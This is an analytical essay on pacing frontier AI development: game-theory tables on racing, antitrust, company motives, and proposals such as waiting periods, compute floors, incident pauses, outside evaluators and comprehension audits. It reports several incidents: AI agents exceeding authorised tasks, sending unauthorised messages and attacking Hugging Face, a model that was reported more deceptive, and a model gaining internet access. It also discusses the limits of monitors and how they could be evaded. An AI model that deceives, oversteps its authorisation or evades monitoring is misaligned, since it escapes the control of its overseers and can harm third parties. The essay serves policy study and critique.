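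Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist. He acknowledges this limit and points to his 2003 work, which showed that even very long delays could be best if future generations count too and the delay makes extinction less likely. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. This is worrying if the people who decide when to launch think mainly of their own lifetimes.

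Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The label fits its advice for the years before such a system exists, when Bostrom would mostly move quickly. But once developers have the system and before they deploy it widely, Bostrom recommends being ready to pause, often for months or a few years. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use its abilities to speed up the safety work. In the simple model, *q* is probably highest at this stage. Bostrom also prefers a rule that responds to test results over a fixed launch date, so that a system that keeps failing its tests has to wait longer.

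Every wait in Bostrom's table depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) examines what this uncertainty means for a regulator who wants to promise both a limit on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, development would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. That estimate comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't a measurement.

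The developer can keep both promises by first putting all its computing power into safety research, then following its original development path. Because computing power keeps growing, the developer can keep to the original pace with a smaller share and use the rest for more safety work. Under fairly pessimistic assumptions about how productive that work is, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario, a plan of this kind could reduce that loss to as little as about 4%. But if it is less than 57% as productive, no plan can keep both promises, and the regulator has to accept more risk or a longer delay.

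## Objections from rivalry, enforcement and existing delays

The calculations in favour of waiting assume that whoever decides to wait also controls when the technology arrives. But several companies and at least two governments are competing to build the most capable AI. A delay that would benefit them if they all waited could harm one that waited alone.

### Rivalry with China

The day after Amodei published his September essay, reporters asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails, but said that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged that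 major AI safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

The US military had already made speed a policy. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a new AI-acceleration strategy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes it as the department's third in four years. In the strategy memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells military leaders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment", which could refer to AI systems or to agreement within the department, and he doesn't estimate either risk.

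Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Fielding a model first gives little advantage if it misidentifies targets. Hegseth's rules cover deployment, not training, so the United States could test models for longer before using them in war and still keep its lead in capability.

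The rivalry objection has three premises: that the leader gains something very valuable, that China would not slow down too, and that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed alone. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, A and B are rival countries or companies, and each can pace or race. The table gives A's payoff and then B's under three assumptions about accidents.

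| What they do | No shared accident | Accident equally likely with one racer or two | Each racer adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A paces, B races | 0, 5 | −3, 2 | −3, 2 |
| A races, B paces | 5, 0 | 2, −3 | 2, −3 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | −5, −5 |

With no shared accident, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B paces, A gets 5 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced.

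The other two columns include an accident that lowers each side's payoff by 20, whoever causes it. If one side races, the chance of an accident is 15%, so each side's expected loss is 3. If the chance stays at 15% when both race, each side should do whatever it expects the other to do. Distrust can still start a race, but neither side gains by breaking a slowdown it expects the other to keep. If the chance doubles to 30% when both race, A should pace even while B races, because pacing halves A's own risk.

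In this example, a small risk of an accident would not change the outcome, because the expected loss has to exceed the 2 that A gains by racing while B paces. The argument about rivalry therefore depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Trump, who thinks the feared events won't happen, is in effect using the first column. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, thinks a race with China could be as dangerous as the one between companies, and hopes for "mutual slowing". Amodei fears both an accident and a Chinese lead. The second fear makes pacing without others look worse, which helps explain why he wants guarantees from them.

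Verification can help even if there is no shared accident, as long as the two sides choose repeatedly. Suppose they choose every month, and each promises to pace until it catches the other racing, and to race from then on. Over ten months, keeping the promise earns 30. Racing secretly for four months earns 20, and racing openly for the remaining six earns 6, for a total of 26. Six months of secret racing brings the total to 34. With these payoffs, cheating is worthwhile only if it goes unnoticed for more than half of the agreement.

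That reasoning fails if a few months of secret work could win the race, because the loser would have no chance to retaliate. "Whoever wins AI wins" seems to be a claim of this kind. If it is true, inspectors would have to detect cheating almost immediately, but slower inspections might be enough if a lead brings only higher sales or better weapons for a while.

It is also uncertain whether China would refuse a mutual slowdown. TechRadar reported that Beijing dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". But foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also complained of "confrontation and malicious competition", which he said would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, so Beijing had some reason to see his proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Its reaction is therefore weak evidence of how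 it would respond to an offer of equal limits.

John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that restrictions would be unlikely to hold until China, the United States and the main AI developers all joined the same talks. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals did eventually discuss limits. That precedent suggests rivals could be willing to negotiate over AI, but compliance would be harder to verify. Satellites could count missile silos, whereas a developer could use a model to help build its successor without any change visible from outside.

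### Employers face a weaker version

Companies that buy AI tools have a similar worry about falling behind. Anna Tavis, who chairs the human capital management department at New York University's School of Professional Studies, calls deployment "pretty much a prisoner's dilemma" in Dunham's *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (2026). She argues that only the government can restrain every employer at once, so a freeze by one company alone is "basically surrender".

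The dilemma is probably weaker for employers than for AI developers, because an employer that moves too fast often bears most of the damage itself. Suppose an accountancy firm gains 2 by automating its tax returns before its rival does, but runs a 30% risk of a serious error that would cost it 10 in refunds and lost clients. The expected loss of 3 exceeds the gain, so the firm should wait even if its rival goes ahead. If the rival makes an error, the firm may gain some of its clients, and it can buy a better tool later.

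This protection disappears when the harm falls on people who can't leave. An insurer that wrongly refuses care may save money, leaving a more careful competitor with higher costs. Tavis is right that a common rule would help here, because being careful would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

Tavis is also talking about a complete freeze on deployment, which few employers need. A company can let AI draft its reports while a person still approves every payment. This caution may set the company back less than managers fear. Demirer and colleagues found that coding agents raised releases far less than code output, so a competitor that delegates everything may gain less than it seems to.

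Until there are common rules, Tavis wants boards, chief executives and personnel departments to decide who vets AI suppliers and reviews their contracts. She says that if a tool causes harm, "to say the vendor did it is not going to work".

### Who a slowdown would bind

Some people who would welcome a slowdown doubt that anyone could enforce it. They argue that a competitor would overtake any company that held back, and that the least scrupulous developers would respond to a law by ignoring it or moving abroad.

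Suppose three developers would reach a dangerous capability after 12, 15 and 20 months, and some of them agree to wait an extra 12 months.

| Who waits | First arrival | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | None |
| The leader | Month 15 | 3 months |
| The leader and the second developer | Month 20 | 8 months |
| All three | Month 24 | 12 months |

The objection is largely right about one company acting alone, because however long the leader waits, the world gains no more time than the leader's lead over the next developer. But an agreement can be useful without including everyone, and this agreement still gains eight months with the slowest developer outside it. The gain could be shorter if the developers who don't wait speed up to take advantage of the delay, or longer if they depend on copying the leader.

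The same limit applies to countries. The United States could slow down for as long as its lead over China lasts without falling behind, but Lifland considers that too little time.

Anthropic's record supports the doubts about voluntary restraint. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Competition was growing at the time, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". A less hostile explanation is that Anthropic had concluded that pausing alone would achieve little. Either way, a promise that a company can withdraw when rivals catch up is a poor guarantee. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is only "morally binding", as Trump put it in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI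 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Another objection is that rules bind only the law-abiding, but this is also true of speed limits, which still slow most drivers. The objection would be serious if the main danger came from developers outside the law's reach, but the best-documented break-ins by AI agents so far have involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all of which a US law could bind. A rule for these companies alone could have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The objection becomes stronger over time, as less careful developers reach the capabilities the leaders have today. Rules for the leaders can't prevent that, but they can gain time to prepare for it.

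### Antitrust law

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told AI leaders in September that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, even those with a good purpose.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects, and judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay their best models, a customer or a prosecutor could argue that they had agreed to limit output. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers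 settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than it may seem. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held that competitors could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe, and it left any exceptions to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because their race was dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

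The carmakers' case also shows why the law shouldn't make an exception whenever companies cite safety. The carmakers were accused of delaying equipment that would have protected the public. A secret agreement among AI developers could likewise delay safer products or keep prices high.

OpenAI representatives have said they talked with Anthropic, Google and other companies about pausing development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Such talks are not in themselves an agreement. Companies can lawfully slow down individually, jointly ask the government for a law that binds them all, or submit a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which may say whether it intends to challenge the agreement. Congress can also grant an exemption, as it did for some voluntary agreements between companies in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

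Antitrust law is therefore more of an obstacle to a private deal than to pacing itself. It also weakens Sacks's suggestion that the companies could settle the matter among themselves, since they would be much safer legally if the government he advises approved the agreement.

### The motives of the companies that ask for rules

Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics suspect that pacing would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

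Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but argues that the September proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that Amodei has supported regulation only where it gave his company an advantage. Under the proposals, for example, the government would require every developer to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

Economists use the term regulatory capture for rules or regulators that come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Compliance costs can contribute to this by favoring large companies. A cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual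 revenue.

Even with an exemption for small companies, whether pacing protects the leaders among the large ones depends on how the rule is designed. A rule that slows every large developer by the same proportion keeps the leader ahead, while one that delays only the most capable model gives rivals time to catch up.

Regulators and auditors can also become too close to the companies they check. Amodei wants outside evaluators with employee-like access, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay the AI evaluators, and argues that if they earned a fifth as much as the company's employees at the next desk, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that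 audited the energy company Enron before Enron's fraud came to light.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research gives this worry some support, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But Karpf's argument is a reason to keep evaluators and give them public funding and legal powers.

Trump went further than Karpf and called the warnings a "HOAX" designed to help China, while Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in killing people in war. When the Associated Press asked about motive, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years.

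The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". They say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

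The signatories hold opposing views on pacing, so their signatures can't be counted as support for it or opposition to it. They include Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published the 2023 pause letter, and the leaders of several groups that want AI development to stop, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

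The centre also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, while Trump's allies object to the company's calls for more regulation. Both complaints could be fair if Anthropic wants rules that suit it, but neither shows whether those rules would be good.

Ten days after the statement appeared, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company in general terms, saying it had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). This may explain why Anthropic competes, but it doesn't answer the charge that competition has weakened its commitments. At the share sale, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

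Anthropic's warnings may also harm the company. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. This is only modest evidence against a purely selfish motive, because companies list many possible problems in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warnings may still have won Anthropic more goodwill than they lost.

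None of this settles whether the warnings are true. A tobacco company that warned of the dangers of smoking while selling cigarettes would be a hypocrite, but smoking would still be dangerous. *The MisAnthropic Statement* itself depends on Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI having some merit, because racing to build it would not be reckless otherwise.

Motive matters most for claims that rest on the speaker's word, such as Amodei's forecast that a group of agents could take over the internet within about a year. Readers have good reason to discount that forecast until he explains how he reached it. The account of the attack on Hugging Face doesn't rest only on his word, because outside investigators examined the agents' messages. The fall in human code review at the company with the doubling target doesn't depend on his honesty either. People who oppose a slowdown also have interests,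 and some are investors who would profit from faster growth.

### Delays that already exist

A deliberate slowdown may be unnecessary if society already absorbs new technology slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how quickly AI transforms society will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. They expect AI to be transformative, but criticise those who assume that superintelligence would simply remove the human and organisational obstacles.

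*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argued that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. A hospital, for instance, has to buy a system, connect it to its records, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, and a better model shortens few of these steps.

In their November article, Kapoor and colleagues call for serious reform of institutions and for a range of defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them, the most neglected defence. The argument becomes an objection to pacing if one adds the claim that existing delays are long enough and will last. The software industry is a good place to test that claim because it adopted AI early and keeps detailed records.

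Some evidence supports the objection that existing delays already slow AI deployment. Releases have lagged far behind code, and total use of new apps has not risen even where the number of apps has. AI research is similar because, no matter how much faster the daily work gets, experiments still need computing power and some decisions still need people.

Two companies removed other delays quickly, without having to wait for people to gradually change how they work. At the company with the doubling target, human review was a bottleneck until managers sent more changes through automated review and approval. In a single day, Anthropic gave many Claude Code users more autonomy by changing a default.

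Organisations can waive some delays but not others. A software company can drop a review rule, but it can't make customers want twice as many apps. A government can shorten the approval process for a medicine, but it can't observe five years of side effects in six months. The delays that organisations can waive are often the ones that catch mistakes, and competitive pressure gives a company a reason to waive them first. Hegseth's strategy openly waives such delays through a board whose task is to remove barriers.

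The remaining delays may also hold back benefits more than harms. A new accounting program is useful only after people learn to use it and change how they work, but a security flaw in it can harm customers on the first day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in an internal test, so slow adoption by OpenAI's customers would not have prevented the attack.

Safety-critical fields may no longer be as slow to adopt AI as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, the delays in these fields are shorter than the time needed to make AI safe to rely on. But Pendleton and colleagues also propose a resilience agenda, so they disagree with Kapoor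 and colleagues more about the speed of adoption than about the remedy.

A clear advantage of resilience over pacing is that it doesn't depend on what rivals do. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better protected against a faulty AI system, whether the system came from California or Shenzhen and whether or not its developer obeyed the law. The company also doesn't need to know when the failure will happen. But resilience only helps people who survive the first failure, so it can't replace prevention where the harm would be permanent.

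Building resilience also takes time. The water company has to install manual controls, train operators and practise switching over. If it needs two years for this and plans to hand the pumps to AI in six months, it can either go without a working backup for 18 months or postpone the handover. Slower deployment of AI to the pumps is then part of becoming resilient. The same argument doesn't justify delaying an AI system that only drafts the company's letters.

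## Ways to slow down and what they would change

The people who run a water company's pumps can postpone handing them over to AI with one decision. Slowing the companies that build frontier models is harder, and during 2026 those companies, outside researchers and governments proposed or tried several ways to do it. The methods differ in what they slow, what triggers them, who checks that a company complies, and how easily a company could evade them.

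Amodei's November essay combines several ways to slow down. It outlines a US law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training, goes into internal use, or is released. Government or licensed private testers could block releases and internal training. Anthropic has started to apply parts of the plan to itself, though Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

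### Waiting periods

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding. A waiting period draws a line between these extremes without listing the allowed tasks. The proposed law would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

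Anthropic itself waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff can use the model for safety and security work from the first day.

Suppose a developer normally takes 60 days to get from one frontier model to the next. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 23% and a 60-day wait would double it. But researchers could keep working with the previous model, so the real delay would be shorter. The table gives the cycle length under three assumptions about how fast research goes without the new model.

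| Research speed during the wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 74 days (+23%) | 120 days (+100%) | 150 days (+150%) |
| Half the usual speed | 67 days (+12%) | 90 days (+50%) | 105 days (+75%) |
| 80% of the usual speed | 63 days (+5%) | 72 days (+20%) | 75 days (+25%) |

At 80% speed, the developer would finish the next model before a 90-day wait ended, so a longer wait would add nothing to that cycle.

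Nobody has published the figure needed to choose the right row for Anthropic, but METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. If giving up AI altogether would cut speed by about half, giving up only the newest model should cut it by less, so the bottom row may be closest to the truth.

This strengthens Häggström's criticism of the 14-day wait. He estimates that six such waits would gain only 84 days, and he notes that this assumes no progress happens during them. If progress continued at 80% of its normal speed, they would gain about 17 days.

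A two-week waiting period also gives staff time to test a new model before it has a chance to tamper with its successor, which is how a model with hidden aims could do the most harm. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. The two weeks are useful for this if the tests can be finished in that time, but they probably couldn't expose a fault that takes a month of use to appear.

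Anthropic currently decides when the waiting period starts and which models it covers. A company could weaken the rule by improving its models in steps too small to qualify, or by using a half-trained version, since the wait begins only after training. The exemption for safety work is also a weak point, because a better method for catching a model's mistakes can also help to train a more capable model. Even an honest researcher might not know whether such work is exempt. An outside evaluator with access to usage logs could check which model did what, but would still have to judge what the work was for.

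### Postponed training and release

Anthropic has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

Six weeks is a substantial delay for the industry. Parekh cites Amodei as observing that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used some of the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are moving too.

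This is better evidence that the company is using the time well than a promise would be. But the 18,000 figure doesn't show how serious the problems were, and most of these repairs probably make the company harder to break into without making its models more honest. The staff transfers may matter more if they last beyond January.

In Gan's pacing scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that starts six weeks late has about 17% more of it than if it had started on time. The developer could use the extra power to train faster and recover part of the lost time, without needing outside approval.

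Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause lasts until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful requests. Customers can keep using the models they already have. Like staged release, this does little by itself to slow work inside the company. Anthropic has also held back full internal deployment of one frontier model, a step that bears more directly on recursive self-improvement.

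### Limits on computing power

A waiting period restricts which model researchers may use. Lifland and colleagues proposed in August that the US government could also restrict how much computing power they may use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, with example figures:

- a temporary pause, in which companies stop improving frontier models and could be required to spend all their computing power on serving customers
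- compute floors, which reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research
- a lag, under which companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research
- a risk cap, under which outside assessors must judge that each company creates less than a 1% existential risk per month

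They see the pause as a stopgap because it is simple to enforce. Either the floors or the lag would replace it, and eventually the risk cap would.

The floors sound as if they would nearly stop progress, but the effect is smaller. In Gan's scenario, a developer normally spends half its computing power on capabilities research, and research speed rises with the square root of the power used. A cut from 50% to 5% would therefore reduce the speed to about a third, not a tenth. The supply of computing power would also keep growing. If *x* is the percentage spent on capabilities research, the months *T* needed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top human experts at almost everything satisfy

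2^(*T*/12) − 1 = 1.83 × √(50/*x*)

With *x* at 50, this takes 18 months. Halving *x* adds 4.1 months, the figure that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives for the same scenario. With *x* at 5, the total is about 33 months. Lifland and colleagues assume that the safety research would also help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, which brings the total down to 28 months. The floors would therefore add 10 to 15 months. Both the square root and the doubling time are assumptions, and a weaker link between computing power and research speed would reduce the added time.

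A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the proposal would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the 25%. A company that used it for capabilities research would then be helping its competitors. Auditors inside the company would check that computing power reserved for customers really went to customers. A company could still get round this by having a friendly customer use the model to generate training data and pass it back. Lifland and colleagues would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data.

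A more basic weakness of the floors is that they add most of the extra months while models are still relatively weak, although the months just before the most dangerous models are worth more. The nine-month lag adds most of its time later. It has little effect if AI hardly speeds up research and a large effect if AI speeds it up a lot, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have less reason to oppose it. Customers would also get each model before the developer's own researchers could use it, which would give outsiders time to find its faults.

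The risk cap limits the danger directly, but the example figure of 1% a month is alarming. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. For comparison, US aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Lifland and colleagues chose the figure because they think it might be achievable while staying ahead of China, not because they consider it acceptable. The cap would also be hard to check. An auditor can measure a share of computing power, but estimating a monthly risk of extinction is a matter of judgement, and a government could pressure the assessors in order to punish a company it disliked.

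All four options need a condition that determines when they start. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be right once companies would rather lay off all their software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing now, but all of them favour moderate trials, such as reserving 5% to 20% of computing power for published safety research.

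Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. Their colleague Jakub Pachocki proposed measuring these increases partly by perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. He expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to around 0.68 to 0.70.

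Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that scores from different companies aren't comparable. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide the same text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 91. The one that splits the passage into 130 tokens averages an error of 0.70 per token, while the one that splits it into 182 averages 0.50 and appears to have gone well past the limit. Measuring the error per character would remove this particular problem, and Pachocki said the limits should also use other measurements.

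### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 responded to specific events. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills under the company's own rules. The largest planned training run remained on hold, but smaller runs continued.

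Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work but that neither was stopping. Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Three months later it announced a longer delay of its own, for different reasons.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for future pauses. Its monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour during training or testing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the work uses, so it slows research a little even when nothing goes wrong.

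An hour is much shorter than the two months for which OpenAI had missed its agents' unauthorised communication, but at the average rate of the July attack, the agents would still have exchanged more than 400 messages and files in that time. The hour also starts only once the monitor has noticed something. The monitor relies partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is trying to do.

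A second, broader pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training has run without live internet access since the pause, and a central system can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. People or software still have to decide to give that order.

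During the September pause, OpenAI also scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Otago Daily Times, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is a rare public example of a developer giving up a release because of how a model behaved, but the delay for customers was short because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

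OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. The earlier review matters more to anyone worried about AI research, since many of the worst risks arise before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that AI models are harder to analyse.

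A written safety case gives outsiders specific claims to challenge, which is better than a general assurance. But OpenAI runs the reviews, sets the pass mark and can change both. Its willingness to drop GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the reviews have some influence on its decisions. A better test would be whether it dropped a model that failed review when a competitor was about to overtake it.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

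Embedded evaluators can check the other measures from inside a company, though they don't slow anything by themselves. They can see which model wrote the training code, how much computing power went to safety, or whether staff really stopped a run. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Amodei says Anthropic's evaluators have started work.

Evaluators can slow deployment only if somebody has to act on their findings. If they find that a model is dangerous, they can tell the company, and perhaps the public, but under a voluntary arrangement the company can release the model anyway or end the arrangement. Amodei's proposed law would instead let testers block a model.

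Even then, a company might look for a lenient evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's remedy for such "evaluator shopping". Companies would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would limit their choice. They would also have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. It is unclear whether enough qualified evaluators exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a separate proposal by OpenAI for explaining how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure danger or who would do the assessing.

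The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed on 29 September, makes outside checks a common promise. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should prevent it from hacking other systems.
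2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The layers are sensible, and the board committee could be useful because it has authority over the managers who want to launch. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord also doesn't set a pace, so a company could satisfy all four layers while training models as fast as its chips allow, as long as the auditor found its controls adequate.

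Earlier in September, a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) had asked for more, calling on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with compliance that third parties could verify. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, so they could use those meetings to negotiate such a framework if they want one and antitrust law permits it.

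### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing whether the developer's staff understand what their AI has built, which none of these evaluators is required to do.

An auditor picks a piece of research or development, such as a completed experiment or a change to the training method, and studies it in advance. The people responsible then attend a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice, similar to a thesis defence. They can use tools to display their work, but not to produce answers. For each important part, at least one of them has to understand the design, what the code does and why they made the main decisions. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

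If the team fails, it has to stop developing that piece, and the company has to hold back any release that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. The length of the delay therefore depends on how well a team understands its AI's work. A team that has kept up loses a few hours, while one that has fallen behind has to stop and catch up.

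Auditors can't examine everything, so the proposal relies on sampling, which has the same limits here as in Utah's acne pilot. If people would fail on 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Sampling can therefore reveal that a company is losing its understanding of its work, but it would miss most individual pieces of poorly understood work.

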